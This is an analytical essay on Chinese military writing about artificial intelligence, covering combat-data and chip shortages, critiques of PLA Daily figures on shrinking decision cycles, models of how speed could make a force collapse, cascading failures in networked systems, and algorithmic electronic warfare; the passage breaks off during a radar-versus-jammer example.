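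Zhu also goes further than Li and Zhao, who wrote about decision aids. He writes about automating decisions in real time, at least in the words InternetUA reports. Scholars from his own university and the National University of Defense Technology were more cautious in the same journal, proposing that algorithms and big data help commanders process information and plan. Zhu's rank makes his article more noteworthy than most, but the article describes only what the PLA should acquire.

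### The missing combat data

Some Chinese officers see AI as a chance to overcome a long-standing technological lag. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But if combat power depends on data and computing power, the competitors start from unequal positions, because each army begins with the data and chips it already has.

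China has not fought a major war since 1979, and Chai and Hsieh consider its lack of combat data a serious handicap. They contrast it with a 2017 American estimate that US military sensors collected more than 22 terabytes of intelligence every day. The figure somewhat overstates the American advantage, because most of the data was presumably unlabelled and had little to do with fighting a force like the PLA. But American forces have had many more chances to check their sensor data against what was actually there.

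Wargames offer a partial substitute, since a computer can play against itself millions of times, turning computing power into data. China has held a national computer wargaming contest since 2017, and its first six rounds drew nearly 100,000 entries from hundreds of military and civilian institutions. Chai and Hsieh think the organisers also want the data. They doubt its value, because games in a closed simulation are too "clean" to resemble battle and an open contest may include badly designed scenarios. For example, a model trained in a simulator that makes radios too reliable would learn to depend on them, and more computing power would not correct this.

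How much the shortage of wartime data matters depends on the task. A navy can photograph foreign destroyers in port and record their radars in peacetime, so it can train the recognition model in the ship example without a war, although navies save some radar settings for wartime. A model that predicts what the destroyer's captain will do after the first missile hits has almost nothing to learn from. The shortage therefore most affects the algorithms for decision, the link that Li and Zhao call the core. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, Georgetown researchers concluded that the PLA wants AI decision systems to compensate for its officers' limited combat experience. But the lack of wars that left the officers inexperienced also limits the data for training those systems.

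### Data that units do not share or report honestly

The ship example also assumes that the satellite unit and the radio unit can combine their records. If one unit records a ship's position every second and another every ten minutes, or if they use different names for the same class of ship, someone has to reconcile the records before a model can learn from them. In 2020 Qi called for the PLA to open data-sharing channels between all its units, which suggests that many were closed. In his 2026 article, Sun still asks for standard interfaces between support platforms, though he is writing about logistics. In the RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) also identify integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization.

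Sun also warns that more data can thicken the fog of war, because real and false reports mix and their growing volume can exceed what a commander can handle unaided. He proposes using more AI to filter and combine the reports. That should help with volume and random errors, but a filter trained on unreliable reports may not recognise them as unreliable.

Some unreliable reports may come from the PLA's own officers. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, connects the problem with Xi's purges of the high command. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Lim argues that the Chinese military press often discusses distorted, incomplete and falsified data but hardly ever links them to political control. Officers who fear punishment have reason to overstate how ready their units are. A model would then make the inflated figures look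 like an objective assessment. This mechanism is plausible, and false readiness reports are a familiar problem in many armies, but Lim infers it from incentives, not from measurements of PLA data.

### Chips and where to put them

The US government restricts China's access to advanced chips, the software for designing them and the equipment for making them. Chai and Hsieh overstated the effect of these controls when they predicted in December 2024 that the PLA would be unable to continue intelligentization, so its fighting power would stagnate or decline. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, after the main controls had begun, and found that it was seeking AI-enabled tools for command, sensing and targeting. The requests don't show that the PLA received these tools, but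 the August 2026 strike planning system suggests that some work has reached the stage of public display.

The controls do seem to hurt China. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg reported on 1 June 2026 that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military had tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Two of the institutions involved, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA. The laboratories evidently still saw advantages in American chips over the Chinese ones they could buy more easily. Their attempts do not show how many chips they received or whether they wanted them for military work. Zhu treats technological self-reliance as a potential strength, particularly if China concentrates on areas such as anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems.

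A chip shortage affects some uses of AI much more than others. A trained model that recognises ships can run on modest hardware, while training a very large model, or running one for many headquarters at once, takes a large cluster of advanced chips. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed, so a country short of chips has a strong reason to work on them. The Decoder reports that the PLA favours rapid, low-cost experiments over waiting for breakthroughs, which suits an army with limited computing power. Sun acknowledges that large models have not yet brought a substantive breakthrough in military command, though he does not blame chips.

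China's defence networks are physically separate from the public internet, so AI-assisted weapons design needs its own classified computing infrastructure, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, summarising a May 2026 South China Morning Post report. The same separation would keep operational data out of commercial data centres, so buying chips would not by itself let commanders use them.

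Sun also notes that large models need big buildings, a lot of electricity and constant maintenance, while a modern command post has to be small, mobile and dispersed to survive. He would therefore put the models in data centres at the rear and leave a few key officers at the front, with machines doing much of the calculation and routine planning that their staff does now. If an enemy cut the link to the rear, those officers would be without both the models and most of the staff who used to do the work.

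## PLA Daily's 2021 figures for the shrinking decision cycle

Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng wanted data and algorithms to drive the decision cycle. In PLA Daily on 18 May 2021, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu gave figures for how much that cycle had shortened. They wrote that the OODA loop took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War and less time in each later war they listed. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, they wrote, armed drones found and struck their targets almost simultaneously. They concluded that war was entering an age of *miaosha*, literally "killing in seconds", a word Chinese gamers use for finishing an opponent with one blow.

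| War | Length of the OODA loop | Reduction since the previous war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24-fold |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | about 9.5-fold |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | 1.9-fold |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | near real time | no figure |

The figures appear in one sentence of a signed article about eight challenges of intelligentized war, and the article gives no source for them. They also don't show a steady acceleration. Because the wars are unevenly spaced, the gains are easier to compare as the time the cycle took to halve. It halved about every 21 months between 1991 and 1999, every 7 months between 1999 and 2001, and every 26 months between 2001 and 2003. The rate after 2003 depends on what "near real time" means. If it means one minute, the cycle halved about every five years. If it means one second, it halved every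 22 months, still slightly slower than in the 1990s.

### Where the figures come from

The figure of 19 minutes is suspiciously exact for a whole war's decision cycle and probably comes from a single air strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) describes an American air controller in Afghanistan who saw Taliban troops and tanks on a ridge, measured their position with a laser range finder and sent the coordinates to the theatre command centre. A B-52 received the target and hit it. The process took 19 minutes, but most targeting took much longer, according to the article. In this case, the target was in plain view, and the controller had authority to order strikes on tanks in that location.

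Other accounts of the war in Afghanistan also treat such a strike as exceptional. The Los Angeles Times' *Afghanistan Yields Lessons for Pentagon's Next Targets* describes how Abdul Rashid Dostum, a Northern Alliance general, asked for air support in November 2001, expected to wait a day or more, and got it within 20 minutes. *Air Weapons* (2002), published by the small American military news site StrategyPage, says the US Air Force aimed to hit targets within 11 minutes but managed it only when its ground observers were in touch with a bomber directly above. Otherwise a strike took from 26 minutes to several hours.

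The ten-minute figure for Iraq may have begun as an American goal. A year before the invasion, General John Jumper, the US Air Force's chief of staff, said the service could detect a target and have a shooter locked onto it in ten minutes or less. In the month of the invasion, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) still described strikes within ten minutes as an Air Force goal. During the war, the Air Force's team for urgent targets often needed only 20 minutes, though closer to an hour was more usual, according to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003). Ten minutes was probably achievable in the best cases. In Aviation Week's *Kill chain timeline now down to 'single digit minutes'*, an Air Force colonel claimed such times based on experience in Iraq and recent tests.

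The three days for the Gulf War look more like a planning cycle. American air staffs wrote an air tasking order, the master list of flights and targets, and distributed it to every unit. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War Nobody Expected*, Jumper recalled that ten years earlier they had to fly the order out to the aircraft carriers. Such planning continued after individual strikes became faster. In 2002, StrategyPage reported that the Air Force still preferred 36 hours' notice for bombing operations. If the three days refer to the same kind of planning, the comparable gain between 1991 and Afghanistan is about twofold, whereas the table implies more than 200-fold.

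The three-hour figure for Kosovo is harder to explain. It may be the time from seeing a mobile target to striking it. It can't include political approval of fixed targets, which took an average of 14 days because more than a dozen governments voted on what to bomb. If Li Shihua and colleagues had counted that approval time, the cycle would have been longer in 1999 than in 1991.

The Nagorno-Karabakh entry covers a different army and a different weapon from the earlier entries. Azerbaijan's armed drones carried both a camera and missiles, so their operators did not have to call in a bomber. But American forces had already used armed Predator drones in Afghanistan, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that by early 2003 their operators could fire a missile in near real time. If the table had included armed drones for every war, "near real time" would have appeared almost two decades earlier.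 People flew those Predators by remote control, so an army could reach this speed without AI.

The figures are therefore not comparable. The first appears to describe a planning cycle, the middle ones a favourable bomber strike and an American target, and the last a strike by a drone that was already above its victim.

### What the figures leave out

Marzolf (2004), in *Time-Critical Targeting*, uses the term "preemptive method" for placing weapons where a force expects targets to emerge. The alternative is to detect a target first and then send a weapon to hit it. The preemptive method shortens the measured cycle because the hours a drone spends circling before a target appears are not counted, but it needs good predictions of where targets will appear. Li Shihua and colleagues recommend something similar when they call for joint forces to position resources in advance.

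Averages also leave out targets that escaped. In 1991 the American-led coalition flew more than 4,700 sorties to hunt Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, but Marzolf reports that postwar intelligence found no proof that the coalition destroyed a single Scud. The Iraqi crews could fire and drive off before the aircraft found them, so Iraq had the faster cycle, at least in that contest.

The May 2021 series gives only the attacker's time, so it can't show which side was faster or by how much. This omission matters because PLA authors value speed relative to the enemy's, as Tang Jiaming does in another PLA Daily article, described in The Strategist's *China military watch*.

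The conditions in Afghanistan would not recur in a war between China and the United States. *Ground-Aided Precision Strike* describes heavy bombers orbiting close to the fighting with no threat from enemy aircraft or missiles. In Kosovo, by contrast, some strike aircraft had to wait for escorts to deal with air defences, and the target might be gone before they could attack. The PLA has countermeasures against every step of the American process, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Scale, Scope, Speed, and Survivability* (2023).

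On the same newspaper page as the May 2021 figures, PLA authors Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao advised units to strike and then scatter before the enemy could complete an OODA loop. They claimed that Yugoslavia's army hid well enough to keep over 80 percent of its combat power through 78 days of NATO bombing.

### Where AI would save time in a precision strike

Two months before the figures appeared, Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili had described the future kill chain in PLA Daily. Their subject was the precision strike, a sudden attack on a few vital targets such as a command post. They divide it into four steps, with command and control throughout:

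1. **Find and identify.** Drones watch places that other sensors miss. Software sorts their data together with material from the internet, recognises the target from images or biometric features, and predicts where it will go.
2. **Track and monitor.** Drones and guided weapons with their own sensors follow the target, so they can attack without waiting for another unit to locate it again.
3. **Strike.** A "cloud brain", meaning planning software that draws on the whole network, knows where each weapon is and what it can do. It assigns the task, and hypersonic missiles shorten the flight.
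4. **Assess the result.** The force checks whether it destroyed the target and needs to fire again. The authors do not explain what AI would add here.

The six steps in the American version are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing the exact position, and "target" includes choosing a weapon and getting permission to use it. Hao and colleagues do not want to automate permission. They write that people must decide whether, when and how to strike, and that AI can then improve every part of command and control. The software may then act by itself under set rules or show the commander a plan for a quick decision.

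Hao and colleagues also expect the kill chain to become a "kill web", in which any suitable sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon and the network finds another route if the enemy destroys a link. Each intelligent weapon runs its own OODA loop while a larger loop runs across the network. They expect this to increase both speed and stability. The stability may be more valuable, because speed doesn't help once the chain is broken.

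Their example of what data analysis can do is the American discovery of Osama bin Laden in 2011. It is a poor example of speed, because the search took almost ten years. Software that has a good picture of a target can recognise the same type again in a fraction of a second, but finding someone who is hiding may take as long as before.

Suppose a strike takes 20 minutes from first detection: 4 to identify the target, 3 to choose a weapon and plan the attack, 5 to get approval, and 8 for the missile's flight. If AI reduces the first two steps to almost nothing, the strike still takes about 13 minutes. To cut the total to seconds, the force must also get approval in advance and have a weapon very close to the target.

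Hypersonic missiles shorten flight time but don't eliminate it. At 1.5 kilometres per second, a missile needs about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres. Major General Daniel Leaf, then responsible for US Air Force operational requirements, likewise pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine that no data link can produce a nine-minute kill chain if the plane is 20 minutes away.

### Engagement time

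The May 2021 article gives one series of numbers for the "decision cycle" without distinguishing between three things the term can mean. Engagement time is how long a force, such as a missile crew, takes to detect and strike one target. Headquarters time is how long a staff takes to change a plan and get units to carry out the new one. Political time is how long a government takes to decide whether to use force, against what, and at what risk.

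AI can most plausibly cut engagement time to seconds, and in air and missile defence it may have to. A warship with a radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile approaching at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later, and at 1,000 metres per second, in under half a minute. If the captain takes 15 seconds to approve a shot, that uses about a sixth of the available time in the first case and more than half in the second. The crew must also track the missile and leave time for an interceptor to reach it.

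Navies have used automatic modes for such defence for decades, since well before current AI. Learning systems could help with the harder attacks that Li Shihua and colleagues describe, in which real and decoy warheads arrive together, cruise missiles fly lower and faster, and swarms attack at once. Software would have to tell real threats from decoys and divide a limited number of interceptors among the real ones. The problem suits a machine because the threat is approaching, the task is narrow, and commanders can set the rules beforehand. Yuan Yun and colleagues had also proposed in 2019 to let machines command in this area.

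Attacks on ground targets can be fast too. General Mike Murray, head of US Army Futures Command, said in 2020 that experiments had cut the time from a satellite or drone detecting a target to artillery opening fire to less than 20 seconds, Breaking Defense reported. This is better evidence for an age of seconds than the last row of the Chinese table, but the figure comes from tests and excludes the shell's flight time, which is roughly another minute for a target 20 kilometres away.

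Li Shihua and colleagues see risks in leaving humans less time to decide. They describe machine learning as a black box whose results people can't fully explain or predict, and they expect risk to grow with autonomy. They warn that if much of the fighting takes place between unmanned systems, nobody can estimate the danger or easily control it.

### Headquarters time

The page with the March 2021 strike article also carries a piece by Wang Kai on "operational transitions", the changes from one phase, direction or action to the next. It shows more of what a headquarters does than a single air strike can. The staff has to decide when to end one action and begin the next, then assign forces, areas, targets and support. Wang wants this cycle to be shorter, but warns that units may fight separately or get in each other's way before new command arrangements have fully replaced the old ones.

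AI could draft the new plan, perhaps in seconds if the data are ready, but a brigade would still need longer than that to refuel, cross a river or move its ammunition. A staff also has to check that units received and understood the order. If new plans arrive faster than units can carry them out, speeding up headquarters further may only create confusion.

Computers and networks have helped headquarters before. The *Network Centric Warfare Case Study* of the US Army's V Corps in Iraq in 2003 argues that better communications let commanders decide faster and coordinate moving forces. In Afghanistan, American air staffs avoided some replanning by scheduling aircraft to be available and choosing their targets later. According to Grant (2002), in *An Air War Like No Other*, aircrews received their targets after take-off 80 percent of the time. This makes strikes faster even if the staff takes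 just as long to write the daily plan.

### Political time

In the American wars behind the figures, approval was often the slowest step. Erwin reports in *Air warfare tactics refined in Afghanistan* that pilots could frequently strike within ten minutes of identifying a target, but a decision from higher command could take hours or days, for example when a clearly identified target was near a mosque or homes. The Los Angeles Times reported that a cumbersome approval process had apparently let the Taliban leader Mullah Omar escape, and that officials later streamlined the process.

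Some of these delays came from military headquarters, and AI could shorten them by showing what is near a target or how certain its identification is. A government must still decide whose deaths it will accept and judge how the enemy may respond. Li Shihua and colleagues expect commanders to face incomplete intelligence and unclear rules of engagement, and a faster computer cannot decide for a government what those rules should be.

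Governments can shorten the wait by authorizing actions in advance. Leaf's answer to the delays over Kosovo was to clear targets and write the rules before aircraft took off. A warship's captain similarly has authority to shoot down an incoming missile without calling the capital, which works well when the missile is a few seconds from the ship. But when political leaders authorize a strike on another country's command post in advance, they decide before they know what the crisis will look like when somebody uses that authority.

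## How a faster decision cycle is supposed to make an opposing force collapse

In a *PLA Daily* article of 28 July 2026 whose title means "Intelligent Means Reshape the Logic of Breaking Command Nodes", He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong argue that AI lets an attacker strike a headquarters before it can escape, and that the strike is meant to stop the enemy's whole force from making decisions. Other Chinese authors think speed alone can do this, because a force whose decisions always come too late stops working as a system. Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng's endless loop of observing and orienting was one version of this idea, but they left out the steps that lead from the loop to collapse.

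### The July 2026 article

He and colleagues argue that the longer a strike takes, the longer the enemy headquarters has to move, go silent or set up decoys. In the older process, a target passes through several officers in turn, and each waits for the one before. He and colleagues want the system, once it has identified the headquarters, to simultaneously assign weapons, plan their routes and work out how to get past the defences.

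If the three jobs take 6, 5 and 4 minutes, doing them in turn takes 15 minutes and doing them at the same time takes 6. The real saving would be smaller, because a missile's route depends on which launcher fires it, and a plan has to be made before anyone can approve it.

Even a modest time saving can matter against a target that keeps moving. Suppose a headquarters moves every 30 minutes and the attacker finds it at a random moment during its stay. A strike that takes 25 minutes arrives in time one time in six, one that takes 15 minutes does so half the time, and one that takes 5 minutes does so five times in six. But cutting a strike from two hours to one gains nothing, since the headquarters will have left in either case.

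The paper also calls for strikes that can be corrected after launch. It compares the older kind of strike to an arrow that has left the bow. In the kind it proposes, weapons keep receiving information about the target and adjust, while the members of a swarm divide the work among themselves.

Modern headquarters are often spread over several sites, which makes destroying them with explosives inefficient. For this reason, He and colleagues focus on how a headquarters moves information, makes decisions and sends out orders. They expect a precise attack on one of these functions to set off a chain reaction, so that a small weapon might achieve as much as a heavy one. They would judge success by how widely the failure spreads. But they give no example of a force that failed in this way, and they don't explain what happens inside one that has merely become slow.

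### From late orders to collapse

The civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, who rejected the idea of a new intelligentized stage of war, stated the link between speed and collapse most directly. They wrote in 2020 that once one side's decision cycle is much faster than its opponent's, the opponent cannot keep up and suffers a systemic collapse. They cite an article about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Go is an odd source of evidence for this claim because the players take turns, so thinking faster never earns an extra move.

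The fuller explanation is American. Friedman (2023), in *Finding the Right Model*, argues that the PLA's use of the OODA loop is a key to understanding how it organises information warfare. Boyd wanted to operate inside the opponent's cycle, so that each new event arrived before the opponent had dealt with the last. The argument has four steps:

1. The faster side acts before the slower side has finished orienting, so the slower side has to observe and orient again.
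2. If the slower side goes ahead anyway, its orders answer a situation that has passed.
3. Its units see that the orders don't fit what is in front of them. Some obey, some improvise and some wait, so they stop acting together.
4. The system loses its function, although most of its soldiers and weapons survive.

Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, finds a similar sequence in one of Boyd's briefings, in a list that begins with uncertainty and doubt and ends with panic and chaos. Price reads the list as a spiral, though Boyd did not call it one. At each stage, recovery becomes harder and takes longer, and the parts of the force trust each other less.

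### Ten minutes against thirty

Suppose an attacking brigade completes a decision cycle in 10 minutes and a defending brigade needs 30. They face each other across a river with a northern and a southern bridge. At noon both headquarters know that the attacker's tanks are driving towards the northern bridge, and the defending staff starts work on an order to send its reserve there.

By 12:10 the attacker has turned its tanks south. By 12:20 it has laid smoke at the northern bridge, as if to cross there. By 12:30 its first tanks are at the southern bridge and its guns are firing on the road between the two bridges. At 12:30 the defender orders its reserve north.

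The attacker has acted three times while the defender has made one decision. The defender will not issue its next order until 13:00, so for half an hour its units act on information that is 30 to 60 minutes old. The attacker's information is never more than 20 minutes old.

The company guarding the southern bridge can see the tanks and stays to fight, while the artillery follows the order and shells the northern bank. The reserve commander hears about both and stops to ask which is right. The defending brigade is no longer fighting as one force, though it has lost almost nothing.

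A defender that is always half an hour behind can still hold a good position for weeks. For it to collapse, the surprises must also make it slower. In Price's spiral, this happens because staffs stop trusting their reports and take time to check them.

Suppose the defending staff needs 5 extra minutes for every enemy action during its previous cycle. Three actions in the first 30-minute cycle stretch the next one to 45 minutes. The enemy fits four or five actions into that cycle, so the following one takes about 52 minutes. The cycle eventually levels off at 60 minutes, leaving the defender stable but taking twice as long as before.

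If each action instead adds 10 minutes, the defender's cycle grows without limit, from 30 minutes to 60, 90 and 120. In general, if the attacker acts every *a* minutes and each action adds *c* minutes to the defender's cycle, the cycle levels off at 30 / (1 − *c*/*a*) minutes when *c* is smaller than *a* and grows without limit otherwise.

In this simple model, then, the defender's collapse depends on whether surprises arrive faster than it can absorb them, not on the three-to-one ratio. A real staff would start ignoring reports long before its cycle reached two hours, which would save time, but it might miss the report that mattered.

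The model also assumes that every action is a real surprise. Three small adjustments to a plan the defender already understands would do the defender little harm. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on a website about Boyd's ideas, argues that a focus on absolute speed can mislead when two sides' loops interact. In its example, the attacker wins by understanding how its opponent interprets events and planning a deception around that. Price adds that a faster tempo isn't always better, since insurgents can keep the initiative while moving slowly and outlasting a stronger army.

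### When deciding takes no time

AI would first have to make the cycle faster, and it can't speed up every part equally. In a hypothetical 60-minute cycle, a force might spend 15 minutes finding and reporting the enemy, 10 deciding, 5 sending out orders, 20 moving units into position and 10 waiting for a missile to reach its target. If a machine makes the decision instantly, the cycle still takes 50 minutes, so it is only 1.2 times as fast. Over five hours, the force could act six times, while an opponent that still needs an hour could act five times.

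Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If deciding takes up a share *f* of the cycle, removing it makes the cycle 1 / (1 − *f*) times faster. Removing it would cut the defender's 30-minute cycle to the attacker's 10 only if deciding took 20 of the 30 minutes. That is possible in a headquarters that spends most of its time waiting for signatures, but unlikely for a brigade that has to move after each decision.

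The gain is much larger when the action is almost instant. If a jamming unit spends 10 minutes deciding and 1 minute on everything else, automating the decision makes it 11 times as fast.

AI could also save time outside the decision itself. If software cut finding and reporting from 15 minutes to 5 as well, the hour-long cycle would take 40 minutes, making it 1.5 times as fast. The steps can also overlap. A headquarters can plan its next action while a missile is still in the air, so it can issue orders more often even if each takes 50 minutes to have an effect.

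The in-flight corrections that He and colleagues want would also help, since a missile that receives new information doesn't have to rely on what was known before launch. But a brigade on the wrong side of a river can't change course in seconds as a missile can.

The enemy can buy computers too, so even a reduction like the one PLA Daily listed in 2021 might give no advantage. He et al. expect both sides to adapt, with the attacker's algorithm trying combinations of routes and decoys while the defender's learns the pattern of the attacks and rearranges the defence.

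### Whether a machine can orient

Besides being fast, the attacker at the river had to realise that the defender was committed to the northern bridge and that smoke there would keep it committed. Boyd called this part of the cycle orientation. Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that orientation needs human judgement.

Boyd's concept of orientation included a person's experience and culture and the way events were unfolding, as well as the processing of sensor data, and it shaped what that person noticed. Johnson argues that machine learning handles only a small part of this. It finds patterns in past data, but wars rarely repeat, and data are scarcest for the events that matter most. People can reason from a few odd clues to the most likely explanation and notice when their own thinking has gone wrong.

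Johnson also expects haste to make people worse at catching a machine's errors, because the more stressful and rushed a situation is, the more likely they are to accept what the machine suggests. Johnson criticises both the Pentagon and researchers writing in *PLA Daily* for planning to automate the decision loop without asking how faster tactical decisions affect strategy. He et al. don't address this question either.

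*Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, takes the opposite view. Responding to critics like Johnson, it argues that AI could get past the limits of human thinking with automated, almost instant decisions, though it also calls for rules on accountability and misuse.

An attacker only needs to orient better than a tired staff that is falling behind, which is a less demanding standard than Johnson's. He also accepts that automation usually helps when the information is good and the judgement fairly predictable, as is often the case in missile defence.

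Part of his case is dated, because he was writing in 2022 about narrow systems, each trained for one task, and later language models cope far better with questions they weren't trained on. His point about missing data is less dated, since a prediction of what an enemy general will do when a plan is failing is still a guess, even from a more flexible model.

If the guess is wrong, the attacker might send its tanks against a dummy position, shell it and report success, all within half an hour.

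### Losing the feedback

White (2026), deputy director of the US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, worries about what happens after such a mistake. He thinks the pursuit of speed is turning the loop into a straight line. First, software merges observing and orienting into instant recognition. Then it anticipates what the enemy will do. Finally, it predicts a single outcome, gives it a confidence score and acts automatically if the score passes a threshold. People set that threshold beforehand and no longer decide whether to act.

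A loop corrects itself because the result of each action feeds into the next observation. White fears that a system which goes straight from prediction to action will lose this self-correction. It can predict an event without identifying why it should happen, so an enemy can feed it false signals and draw it into a response the enemy has planned for. It can also miss events that have no counterpart in its training data. White does not claim that such systems are always a mistake. He includes existing air defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, where speed may save the crew.

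In the river example, the attacker could keep acting on a mistake if it lost the feedback. If its software acts every 10 minutes and a person reviews the software's picture of the situation every 30, the software can take three actions on a false assumption before anyone notices.

An article in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator takes a more favourable view of prediction. It describes a loop of four steps: predict, act, indicate and model. According to the article, people already work this way because they learn what to expect from doctrine and training. It claims that they can act on a prediction at once and still learn, provided they actively look for signs that it was wrong, and that they learn more thoroughly this way than with the OODA loop.

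This is a good answer to White if armies do look for those signs. He and colleagues include some feedback in their design, since their weapons update the target's position in flight and their algorithms learn from simulated attacks. But a position update only helps the missile hit the chosen vehicle, so if that vehicle was never a command post, the missile will still hit the wrong target.

White's remedies include teams that try to fool their own side's AI, and exercises in which staff reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan by hand. He also wants commanders to demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less certainty when defending against a fast attack. All of these take some time, although much of the work can be done before the fighting starts.

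### What the slower side can do

A defender can stay stable without matching the attacker's speed. In the river model, it does so if its headquarters spends less time on each surprise than the 10 minutes the attacker needs to create one.

Delegation is the most direct way to speed up decisions. If a company commander at a bridge may call in artillery and block the road without asking, headquarters does not have to work out a response. Armies call this mission command. Senior officers set the aim, and junior officers choose how to achieve it. Johnson thinks it can speed up the decision cycle because people who share an outlook need fewer instructions.

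But delegation works only if junior commanders know what the others are trying to do. Otherwise, two companies that each respond sensibly to what they see might both leave the same road open. Boyd wanted the faster rhythm of the lower levels to fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones so that the force would stay coordinated. Johnson also thinks that better sensors, which let generals watch a small fight from far away, will tempt some of them to run it themselves instead of delegating.

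Dispersal reduces the damage from a successful strike. In the looser networks that Jia and Wang expect, several cheap unmanned units can do the same job, so the rest can carry on when some are lost. They make this claim only about the battlefield level. The force as a whole would still depend on command centres, airfields and radar stations.

Dispersed units also have to communicate, and Boyd preferred to attack the connections between the enemy's strong points. Price suggests these connections are often easier to reach than the strong points. Messages can also reveal a headquarters, which He and colleagues expect AI to recognise by the rhythm of its decisions, the paths its information takes and the power of its transmissions. A headquarters that tries to speed up by sending more messages may therefore be easier to find.

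Plans prepared in advance save the time a staff would spend devising a response. He and colleagues recommend a library of plans tested in a detailed simulation of the battlefield. A defender could use such a library too. If the staff at the river had already worked out what to do if the tanks turned south, it could have sent a code word instead of a new order. But somebody still has to recognise which plan fits, and an enemy who knows the library can imitate the conditions for the wrong one.

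None of these measures depends on a faster computer, and Boyd might have approved. His 1987 briefing, recently republished as *Organic Design for Command and Control*, listed American command failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and noted that institutions had responded with more sensors, computers and satellites. Price describes Boyd's own design as relying on constant interaction among the parts of a force so that the force could keep adapting.

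### Collapse without an enemy strike

Speed can also expose the side that has it to the collapse it is meant to cause in the enemy. In a 12 November 2026 *PLA Daily* article mainly about how combat systems develop, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng warned that closer connections make a force more effective but also more fragile. An enemy can poison the data a model learns from, cut command links or mislead sensors. If one node fails, they write, the system's automated decisions can quickly spread the failure until the whole system collapses.

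A false report of a landing could lead to this kind of collapse. Suppose one sensor reports enemy ships off a beach where there are none. Planning software moves missiles to cover the beach, supply software sends ammunition after them, and the air defences shift to protect both. Other systems detect this movement and treat it as evidence that the landing is real. Each program's response is reasonable given the one before it, but by the time an officer checks the original report, the other beaches are poorly defended.

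If every node that receives an error passes it to two more within a minute, an error that starts in one node reaches more than a thousand new ones in the tenth minute. If each node passes it to fewer than one other on average, the error dies out. White's example of rapid spread is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms cut the value of the American stock market by roughly a trillion dollars within minutes.

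Johnson explains the danger using sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents. Failures in a complex system are hard to foresee, so the people closest to them should be free to respond. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly triggers the next, so somebody at the centre has to act before the failure spreads. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs local freedom and central control at the same time, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both.

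Sheng and colleagues propose three safeguards. The first is to replace chains of command links with a distributed mesh, so that losing one link does not cut off everything behind it. The second is to separate functions such as sensing, deciding and striking into modules that different platforms can share. The third is to use AI to watch for signs of trouble and quickly isolate faulty parts.

The mesh protects mainly against broken links. A node that still works but sends false information can reach more neighbours in a mesh than in a chain, so stopping the error from spreading depends largely on isolating the node. Isolation would probably also have to be automatic to keep up with automated decisions. An enemy who could make healthy nodes look faulty might then cause the system to disconnect them.

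## Algorithm against algorithm in electronic warfare

In electronic warfare, each side tries to find, jam or deceive the other's radars and radios while keeping its own working. Changing frequency doesn't require moving troops or burning fuel, so a machine that decides faster can also act faster. On 1 January 2026, the website of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, republished an article from a Chinese military website on how AI is changing electronic warfare. According to Chinascope's English summary, *People's Daily: AI Revolutionizes Electronic Warfare*, the article concludes that algorithms are becoming decisive in combat.

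### From hours to seconds

A conventional system measures a signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and the gaps between them, then looks for a match in a library of known radars. According to Chinascope, the article argues that such a system may need hours to analyse an unfamiliar radar, while an AI system that learns can compare the signal with past and live data and interpret it within seconds.

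That interpretation is a guess based on the new radar's resemblance to known ones. If its pulse rate rises in the same way as a known tracking radar's, the model infers that the new radar is tracking something. This inference will be wrong if the new radar's designers copied that pattern for another purpose.

The article also claims that intelligent electronic warfare is moving from experiment to deployment, which is hard to check. Colonel Larry Fenner, who commands the US Air Force's spectrum warfare wing, doesn't think the technology is ready yet, according to El Cronista's *Advierten que la Tercera Guerra Mundial estaría cada vez más cerca*. Chinese research is active. The journal 系统工程与电子技术 (2026) called for papers on intelligent electronic countermeasures, with specialists from the National University of Defense Technology and state electronics institutes on the editorial panel. But submissions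 had to include a certificate of secrecy review, so the published papers may omit the most important work.

### One exchange between a radar and a jammer

Take a warship's radar and a jammer on an approaching aircraft:

1. The radar changes its frequency and the spacing of its pulses.
2. The jammer measures the new signal and estimates what kind of radar it is and whether it is searching or guiding a weapon.
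3. The jammer chooses a response. It can drown the aircraft's echo in noise or send back a delayed copy of the pulse. A delay of 10 microseconds creates a false aircraft 1.5 kilometres behind the real one.
4. The radar's software detects signs of jamming, such as noise from a single direction or a target that moves impossibly, and changes the settings again.
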